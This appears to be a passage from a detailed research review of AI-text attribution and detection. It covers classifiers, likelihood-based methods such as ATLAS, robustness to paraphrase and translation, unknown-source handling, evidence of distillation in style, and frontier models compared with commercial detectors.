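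### What a classifier learns

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on five chat models from 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They collected 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. Their classifier is an open language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, h, followed by a final layer that turns h into a score for each candidate k:

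s_k = w_k · h + b_k

P(source k | text) = exp(s_k) / sum of exp(s_j) over all candidates j

Training adjusts the language model and the weights w and b so that the true source gets a high probability. For example, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier named the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

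To find out which cues carried this signal, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9 |
| Letters put in random order instead | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
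| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |

Much of the signal comes from word choice, since scrambling the word order lowered accuracy by only about six points. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words still reached 85.5%. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

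Some of these habits are more common in chat replies than in essays. The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy, but a pupil would probably delete an opening like "Certainly!" before handing in the work. However, the results for paraphrased and translated answers suggest that the models also differ in the content of their answers.

Clues that work well for detection can be poor for attribution. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) rebuilt a system from a 2023 competition. On English text, features based only on how predictable each token was gave an F1 of 0.89 for telling human text from machine text, but 0.48 for identifying which of six models wrote a text. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.56 on detection and 0.57 on attribution. The six models were old and came from only two families, so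 the attribution task was unusually hard.

### Which candidate makes the text most probable

The second approach starts from Bayes' rule. The probability that candidate k is the author and writes text y equals P(k) × p(y | k), where P(k) is the prior, the probability that k is the author before anyone reads the text. It also equals p(y) × P(k | y). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(y) gives the posterior, the probability that k is the author given the text:

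P(k | y) = P(k) × p(y | k) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the sum of P(j) × p(y | j) over all candidates j.

Suppose a school knows that a model wrote an essay, and that 70% of its chatbot users use model A, 20% use B and 10% use C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Log-likelihood of the essay | −200 | −198 | −199 |
| Likelihood relative to A | 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Prior × relative likelihood | 0.70 | 1.48 | 0.27 |
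| Posterior | 29% | 60% | 11% |

B is the most likely author even though few pupils use it. If B's log-likelihood had been −199, A would have been the most likely, at 46%. With equal priors, the posteriors would be 67% for B, 24% for C and 9% for A, the same probabilities that classifier scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give. A classifier trained on equal numbers of texts from each source has equal priors built in, so a user who knows that one model is far more popular should adjust the classifier's probabilities.

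Self-recognition is the special case of one candidate against all others:

P(A | y) = P(A) × p_A(y) / (P(A) × p_A(y) + (1 − P(A)) × p_other(y))

The term p_other is the average likelihood under the other possible authors, weighted by their priors. In the example it is 5.83 times A's likelihood, so A's posterior is again 29%. The remaining 71% is the probability that B or C wrote the text, and the formula for A alone doesn't divide it between them.

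A model checking whether it wrote a text can calculate p_A but cannot directly calculate p_other. Without that second term, a text to which any model would assign high probability looks like the model's own. The perplexity score in *LLM Self-Recognition* has this weakness. The implicit reward includes a second term, the likelihood under the base model, but this means it tests for aligned writing in general rather than for one model's writing.

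*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) replaces the missing term with a prediction about A. If A wrote the text, the average surprise of its tokens should be close to A's average entropy. In the earlier example, a model gives "river" a probability of 0.5 and "thief" and "weaver" 0.25 each, so its entropy is 1.04. A writer who used the three words equally often would produce an average surprise of 1.16, and one who always wrote "river" would produce 0.69. With enough text, either difference would show that the model wasn't the author.

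They prove that both kinds of error, false attributions and misses, shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. But the guarantee covers only sources that the test can distinguish from A. A writer who used "river" half the time and "thief" the other half would cause an average surprise of exactly 1.04, so the test could not distinguish that writer from A, however long the text.

Likelihood methods also need token probabilities. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish everything needed to compute them. OpenAI and Google provide them for some models, but Anthropic doesn't provide them for Claude. Radvand and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by sampling a model repeatedly, and about 1,000 samples were usually enough.

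Another method is to build a stand-in for each source from examples of its text. *kNNProxy* (2026) did this for the four 2023 models in DetectRL and attributed each text to the source whose stand-in gave it the highest likelihood. It was right 84% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused Claude with Llama 2 or PaLM 2.

### How ATLAS works

Ko and colleagues also build stand-ins. Their system, ATLAS, uses one open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps its weights fixed. For each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) it learns a short prefix and a small correction to some of the weights:

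W_k = W + B_k A

W is an original weight matrix, A is a small matrix shared by all the families, and B_k is a matrix used only for family k. This method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a number of parameters equal to only 0.33% of the model's total. Training on a GPT text adjusts A and GPT's B_k to make the text's tokens more probable. The training never requires the model to identify which family wrote a text.

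To attribute a new text, ATLAS computes the probability of every token under each of the five adapted versions. Adding up the logarithms and choosing the highest total would be Bayes' rule with equal priors. However, a few tokens with extreme probabilities could then outweigh hundreds of others. ATLAS therefore compares the versions token by token and caps each ratio at 1:

r_k,t = product over the other families j of min(p_k(y_t) / p_j(y_t), 1)^(1/T)

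Here p_k(y_t) is the probability of token t under version k. If version k gives the token the highest probability, r is 1. Otherwise, r falls towards 0 as other versions give the token higher probabilities than version k does. T controls how sharply r falls. ATLAS averages r over all the tokens and over four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), then attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

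Suppose a text has ten tokens and only two candidates, Claude and GPT. The Claude version gives nine of the tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the last one 0.001, while the GPT version gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities favours GPT by about 13 to 1 because of the last token. With the cap, Claude scores 0.92 and GPT 0.91, so the other nine tokens put Claude slightly ahead. The capped score is not a probability, so a user can't simply multiply it by a prior.

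### Accuracy on new subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, using one model version from each family, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tested it on new kinds of text (patents and forum questions), on later versions such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and on new kinds of text from later versions. All the texts were plain prose of roughly 90 to 220 words. The table compares ATLAS with the classifier from Sun, Yin and colleagues, retrained on the same texts, and random guessing would score 20%.

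| Test texts | ATLAS (%) | Classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and versions | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| New subjects | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| New versions | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| New subjects and new versions | 74.3 | 65.3 |

The two methods are nearly equal on familiar text, but the likelihood method is clearly better on later versions. In a smaller training run, the cap on token ratios accounted for 4.6 points of accuracy on later versions. Even with only 1,000 training texts per family, ATLAS did better on later versions than any of the four classifiers in the comparison with about 30,000.

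ATLAS's errors on new versions were mostly false attributions to Claude. When the subjects were also new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. If the five families had written equal numbers of texts, an attribution to Claude would be right at most 57% of the time, even though ATLAS recognised more than 92% of the texts Claude wrote.

A second benchmark used seven small open models, with news texts for training and essays for testing. ATLAS reached 95.7%, compared with 62.2% for the best classifier. When the models revised or continued text written by people, ATLAS fell to 41.9%, which was still the best result.

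Ko and colleagues also tested detection on their own benchmark. ATLAS and the trained classifiers had AUROCs of at least 96.8% in all four settings, while IRM ranged from 54% to 74%. They list another detector as ReMoDetect, but the model they describe is an ordinary GRM reward model without the extra training that Lee and colleagues used. Its AUROC was between 73% and 82%, far higher than those of the GRM models on DetectRL, but it caught only 15% to 31% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. An ordinary reward score therefore still helps detect text from models as recent as Claude Opus 5, but it works much less well than a system trained on text of the same kind.

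### What survives editing

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can still be identified from its text as the obvious clues are removed. Eight models from different families answered 799 English prompts and their Persian and Chinese translations. A simple classifier combined measurements of layout, grammar, words and meaning. The table gives its accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 12.5%.

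| Version of the text | English | Persian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Start and end cut off | 76.1 | 83.0 | 79.9 |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 67.0 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| Everything paraphrased | 71.9 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| Everything paraphrased, then all the clues above removed | 55.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

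Even on the most heavily altered English text, the classifier was more than four times as accurate as guessing. Its accuracy started below the 97.1% reported by Sun, Yin and colleagues, probably because it was simpler and had only about 640 training answers per model.

Models were easier to tell apart in Persian and Chinese than in English. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on 928 machine-written books in six languages and found a similar pattern. With few training books, results were best in Chinese and relatively poor in English. The paper suggests that the models write English equally well but Chinese with varying quality, which gives a classifier more differences to use.

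The clues mostly don't carry over between languages. Modarres and colleagues' classifier scored 39.0% on Chinese and 34.8% on Persian after training on English, and 19.7% on English after training on Persian. They left word-based features out of this test because those depend on the language. Someone checking Persian essays would therefore need Persian training texts.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. For the most heavily altered English texts, it was about 22% using only the first 50 words, about 27% using only the last 50, and about 50% using the full text.

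The type of assignment made an even larger difference. On kinds of prompts that the classifier had not trained on, it named the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 39% of texts that combined supplied notes and 36% of rewritten passages. Polishing a pupil's draft leaves little room for a model's own habits, so attribution is weakest for a very common use of chatbots.

When both models came from the same family, Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 83% accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B with 61% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

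These figures may be too optimistic for someone who doesn't know how a text was edited. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained on text altered in the same way as the test text, and Modarres and colleagues appear to have done the same. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier only on seven models' unedited summaries of financial risks. It named the source of 98.7% of new unedited summaries and 96.7% of those translated into another language and back. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0%, about twice the rate for guessing, after a rewrite in the style of human company reports.

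A similar classifier trained on examples of each kind of rewriting scored above 99% on all four kinds. When Armstrong left one kind out of the training, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4%. Much of the evidence of a text's source therefore survives rewriting, but a classifier may need training on rewritten text to use it.

### When the true source is not on the list

All these systems divide 100% of the probability, or its equivalent, among a fixed list of models, so they can wrongly attribute a text to one of those models when its true source isn't on the list. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4, then gave it answers from Grok, which it hadn't been trained on. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

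A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Armstrong used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible sources. The method uses texts held back from training to adjust the sets so that they include the true source for 95% of similar texts. The system names a source only when the set contains exactly one.

This worked well for paraphrased text, where the system gave a single wrong name only 0.3% of the time. But for text rewritten in the style of company reports, it gave a single name 54.7% of the time, and three quarters of those names were wrong. The 95% guarantee applies only to text like the examples used for the adjustment.

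Recognising that a text came from none of the known models is a somewhat different problem. Armstrong left out each of the seven models in turn and measured how well a classifier separated the missing model's text from text by the other six. The AUROC ranged from 77% to 99%, depending on which model was left out.

More training data can make a classifier worse at handling text from a model it has never seen. Greco and colleagues tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data and using a confidence threshold to decide when a classifier should decline to name an author. With more training books, a fine-tuned multilingual language model did worse on books by the missing model in Italian, Chinese and English. A much simpler classifier based on short sequences of words and characters improved, and became the best method in five of the six languages. They suggest that the larger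 model had become overconfident and assigned unfamiliar books to authors it knew. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), an earlier study of machine-written books in English, the best method scored only 0.58 out of 1 at declining to name a source for books by a missing model.

Adding the missing model to the classifier is the more lasting solution, but retraining on the new model's texts alone tends to make the classifier worse at recognizing the old models. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, avoid this by freezing the part of the system that turns a text into numbers. For each source, they store only a count of its texts and some totals computed from the numbers for those texts. When a new model appears, they compute its totals, add them to the stored ones and solve a single equation for the new classifier, without needing the old texts.

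The classifier first covered five sources, one of them human, and was then updated to cover a sixth. After the update, its F1 was 0.90 on the old sources and 0.80 on the new one. All the models were from 2024 or earlier. Updating the classifier still requires someone to notice that a new model exists and collect its texts.

Distillation also makes attribution harder, because a model that isn't on the list may have learned to write like one that is. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then tested it on six public models, each trained on answers from one of those families. ATLAS attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to the family it had learned from.

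This version could also reject a text if none of the three adaptations gave it a higher probability than the unmodified Qwen model did. It rejected 68% and 75% of the texts by two models with no reported link to the three families, and at most 30% of the texts by any distilled model.

ATLAS also attributed 90.6% of the texts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT and 85.2% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Claude. These figures measure resemblance and don't show that either developer used distillation. The resemblance can also change between models from the same company. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax's M2.7 model to Claude, but 56.4% of those by its M3 model to GPT.

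A distilled model still writes somewhat differently from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished three distilled models from their teachers with accuracies of 75%, 78% and nearly 100%, but its training data included text from both the distilled models and the teachers.

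## Asking a frontier model to name the source without a candidate list

The most capable general-purpose models can now name a text's source without the labelled texts and fixed list of candidates that trained classifiers need. Desai and colleagues gave a model a single text and asked it to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote it.

The texts came from 34 models made by 11 labs. The oldest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, dates from September 2024 and the newest, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from October 2026. Each model wrote up to 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds from the same prompts, for 2,542 texts in total. The median story was about 2,000 words long, and the median article or op-ed was about half that.

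Five models then tried to identify the source of every text: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Argon from Google, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They had no web access, tools or list of candidates. They were prompted to list the features they noticed, quote an example of each, name the model it suggested, and weigh this evidence before answering.

### Lab, family and exact model

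The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right lab, the right family (such as Claude Opus) and the right exact model (such as Claude Opus 5.5). It also splits the lab result by the source of the text.

| Model naming the source | Lab, all texts | Lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lab, texts from the other eight | Family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
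|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek's 11.1% is worse than always answering "Google", which would have been right for 14.7% of the texts. Despite the 99.8% result, a user can't always trust Fable 5.2 when it names one of the three big labs. It was right 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI", because it also attributed many texts from xAI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot to those labs. It named the other labs less often, but was right 79% of the time when it did.

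These low figures depend heavily on the mix of texts. Models from the eight smaller labs wrote 62% of the test texts, which is probably far more than their share of everyday use. Suppose they wrote 10% of the machine-written stories that reach an editor, and models from the three big labs wrote 30% each. If Fable 5.2 made errors at the same rates, an answer of "Anthropic" would be right about 94% of the time.

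Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, and for roughly a quarter of texts by the seven models released in the second half of that year. For the 24 models released in 2026, it was right once in 1,792 texts. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

Fable 5.2's training cutoff explains only part of this, because its knowledge runs to June 2026 and eight of those 24 models came out before then. Besides knowing a version's name, a model probably needs to have seen a lot of text that people had labelled with that name, and such text takes time to accumulate.

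Desai and colleagues suggest that exposure also explains why the three big labs are much easier to identify. They found the same pattern when they asked models to name human authors. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of recent stories by authors it had separately rated as very familiar, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know. A lab outside the big three can also be easy to identify. Fable 5.2 correctly named Mistral for 92% of its texts, compared with 57% for Moonshot, 52% for Alibaba and 2% for MiniMax.

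Opus 5.5's ability to name the source carries over to other languages, unlike that of the simple classifier Modarres and colleagues tested. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.2% of op-eds written by the three big labs' models in seven languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Bulgarian, compared with 99.1% of their English ones.

It is less clear how well this method works on short texts, because only 29 of the 973 English texts from the big three had fewer than 500 words. Opus 5.5 got the lab right for all 29, but a single paragraph could be much harder. The test also used unedited texts, whereas a pupil or journalist may edit a draft before anyone checks it.

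### Whether a model knows its own lab's writing best

If these results came from self-recognition, each model should do best on text from its own lab. The table gives the percentage of each lab's texts that each model identified correctly.

| Model naming the source | Anthropic texts | OpenAI texts | Google texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
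| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.2 | 82.7 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5 | 30.8 | 0.0 |

The three strong models were all slightly worse on their own lab's texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not name DeepSeek for any of its lab's 150 texts.

Sol answered "OpenAI" for 71% of all the texts, which makes it look like an exception. It gave that answer for 83% of OpenAI's texts and about 70% of everyone else's, a difference of 13 points. It answered "Anthropic" for 68% of Anthropic's texts and about 16% of the rest. So Sol distinguished Claude's writing from other text much better than it distinguished the writing of its own lab, OpenAI.

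The results for individual models are similar. Opus 5.5 and Argon each recognised the other's writing better than its own. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 84% of its own texts, its lowest score on any model from the big three, while Argon named Anthropic for at least 95% of them. On Argon's texts, Argon was right 87% of the time and Opus 5.5 was right 99% of the time.

Novelty can't explain this. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks before Argon, so it is very unlikely to have seen Argon's writing in training. Opus 5.5 also never gave its own exact name for a text it had written, though it may not have known that name.

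All this suggests that the models rely on general knowledge of how each lab's models write. They evidently don't need self-recognition to identify a lab, though this doesn't show that they lack it, since nobody told them that they might have written some of the texts.

### The habits that distinguish the labs

The five models' explanations contain hundreds of thousands of observations, such as that a text hedges its numerical claims. Desai and colleagues used Opus 5.5 to group observations that described the same habit in different words, then counted how often each habit came up for each lab. They built each lab's profile only from texts that the model had correctly attributed to that lab.

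Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed on how the three big labs' models write. They described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details, and favouring aphorisms. They described Claude as fair to opposing views, drily witty and inclined to end quietly. Gemini's texts had many adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and its news articles contained invented sources and quotations.

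Some of the clues were typographic. GPT used curly quotation marks and left out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude put spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixed curly and straight quotation marks. In one printed example, Fable 5.2 attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash partly because of its mixed apostrophes, a clue that a word processor could remove automatically.

A model's explanation doesn't prove which features produced its answer. Fable 5.2 and Argon mentioned punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 did, yet Opus 5.5 and Argon were about equally accurate on the big three. This suggests punctuation isn't essential. So does Sun, Yin and colleagues' finding that a classifier lost only two points of accuracy without punctuation and formatting. Removing the typographic clues and asking the same models again would be a better test.

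Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained their answers in just as much detail, but the answers were much worse. The habits they associated with GPT were so general that both models found those habits more often in other labs' texts than in GPT's. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

### Why Kimi and GLM pass for Claude

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 named Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, but none of those by K3. Similarly, it recognised at least 80% of the texts by each of three earlier Qwen models from Alibaba, but almost none of those by the two Qwen3.8 models. It attributed most of the Qwen3.8 texts to GPT.

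Desai and colleagues point out that this fits reports of distillation. A joint advisory by US agencies reported in September 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Zhipu had run a 17-day campaign to collect outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. The three strong models also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk had testified in April 2026 that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

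Fable 5.2's record with earlier Kimi and Qwen models counts against the simpler explanation that a model falls back on a famous name when it doesn't recognise a text. Fable 5.2 could recognise how those labs' models used to write, and it correctly attributed OpenAI and Google models released after its training data ended. If Kimi K3 still wrote like K2.6, Fable 5.2 should have named Moonshot at least some of the time.

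When the three models attributed texts by freely downloadable models to Claude, most of their explanations cited few of the habits that set Claude apart, so the models were probably guessing a name they knew. The exceptions were the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in which all three noted the same dry wit as in Claude's texts, and Argon also noted the spaced dashes.

The strongest check doesn't rely on any language model's judgement. Desai and colleagues measured how often each model used the 150 most common words, along with 16 other features such as colons and sentence length. They expressed each rate as z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and calculated a distance between every two models:

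distance(A, B) = average of |z_A − z_B| over all the features

The distances here are Burrows' Delta, an established measure in the study of human authorship. Two random halves of one model's texts were about 0.2 apart, so two models can hardly be closer than that. The newest models from Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax, except Qwen3.8 27B, were only 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model of the big three. The same labs' earlier models were at least 0.27 away.

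The closer a model's style was to Claude's relative to GPT's by these distances, the more of its texts the three strong models attributed to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Picking a famous name regardless of style would not produce that pattern.

Recent models from many labs share a dense style with long strings of nouns, which might make any new model resemble Claude or GPT. To test this, the researchers removed the part of each feature that six measures of density could predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in all three kinds of writing, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. The typical shift towards Claude shrank to 60% of its original size, so density explains some but not most of the resemblance to Claude.

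The three strong models also switched from naming Claude as the source for MiniMax's M2.5 to naming GPT for M3. ATLAS, which uses a completely different method, made a similar switch between M2.7 and M3.

The resemblance therefore seems real, but its cause is less certain. A model could pick up Claude's habits from web pages that people wrote with Claude, instead of through distillation. Distillation also doesn't always make a model write like Claude. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 named Alibaba for 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B. Alibaba may have copied skills such as programming without copying much of Claude's prose. An attribution to Claude is evidence of a style that Claude shares with a few other models, but it doesn't prove that one lab copied another.

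### How the same models compare with trained detectors

Sol rarely named the right lab, but it was among the best at deciding whether a person or a model had written a text, so the two abilities are evidently separate. In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI found Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors. Desai and colleagues extended that work to 72 models and also asked who had supplied a text's ideas, since a person can write up a model's plot or argument, and vice versa.

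Ten models and three trained detectors were tested on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. The table gives the main results for prose, in percent. The first column covers the 9,687 English texts that were certainly written by people, and the last covers texts in which a model wrote, rewrote or polished a person's ideas. ProseLens is a research detector.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully machine-written texts caught | Human ideas in machine prose caught |
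|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00 | 96.7 | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| ProseLens | 0.03 | 93.9 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10 | 98.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10 | 98.9 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15 | 93.4 | 62.5 |

Pangram's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, so the test can't distinguish its rate from Carbon's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) supports a very low rate, because Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100 older web pages used as a control. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, and another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Carbon.

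Some of these public collections may have been in the models' training data, but accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points on 200 stories that people or models wrote after the training data of Opus 5.5 and Sol ended. The models also sometimes gave an early date in a text as the reason it must be human. For Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon, changing every year to 2026 altered at most four of 190 verdicts on prose and at most four of 190 on ideas. Asking the same question twice altered about as many.

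The last column of the table is harder to interpret because some of those texts had barely changed. In the most lightly edited version of one collection, the model had altered a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so the researchers did not score Pangram on these texts.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of a set of research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI, but that Pangram's error rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI. A university that permits light AI editing could therefore accuse many students who followed its rules.

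Deliberately disguised text can also escape detection. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate particular authors and ran the results through three commercial detectors, including an earlier version of Pangram. According to The Decoder, the detectors missed up to one in five of the imitations overall, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. Desai and colleagues included texts from this test in their collection but don't report results for them separately.

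Cost could also affect the choice, since Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices and Pangram cost $376. Sol's output also includes reasons for its verdict, which an accused writer can dispute.

### What changed since the near-chance results of 2025

Bai and colleagues asked ten models to pick the exact model that wrote a text from a list of ten names. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, no better than guessing. Fable 5.2 still can't name the exact model when the source is recent. Its score of 10.7% is close to theirs, but it had no list to choose from, so a guess would almost always be wrong.

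Scoring the earlier answers by lab would not have eliminated the gap, however, because Bai and colleagues' models named GPT or Claude for at least 94% of the texts, regardless of which model wrote them. Sol still named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% of texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99%. Even Fable 5.2 named those two labs for 54% of texts, although their models had written only 24%.

The request for evidence may have helped, but the researchers measured its effect only on the question of human or machine authorship. Compared with a bare question, the full prompt raised Sol's accuracy on who had supplied the ideas from 85.0% to 97.0%. Its accuracy on prose, which is closer to the task of recognising a lab's style, rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%. Sol failed to name most labs even with the full prompt, so the prompt alone isn't enough.

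Desai and colleagues' texts were mostly much longer than Bai and colleagues', but length probably explains little of the difference in results, since Bai and colleagues' models were no better at naming the source of longer texts than of shorter ones.

That leaves the models themselves, which have been compared directly on detection. GPT-5, one of the ten models in the 2025 test, answered the same human-or-machine prompt as Fable 5.2 on the same 860 documents. GPT-5 judged the prose correctly in 71% of them, and Fable 5.2 did so in 92%. Across 61 models, accuracy on prose and ideas together had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of ability.

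The evidence that models are getting better at naming the lab covers only a few weeks. Accuracy on the eight smaller labs rose from 19.8% with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, to 35.1% with Fable 5.2, released in November. Fable 5.2 may be a larger or otherwise stronger kind of model, so its later release may not fully explain the gain. Nobody appears to have asked GPT-5 to name the lab behind each of the new texts, which would show how much of the improvement since 2025 came from the models and how much from the change of task.
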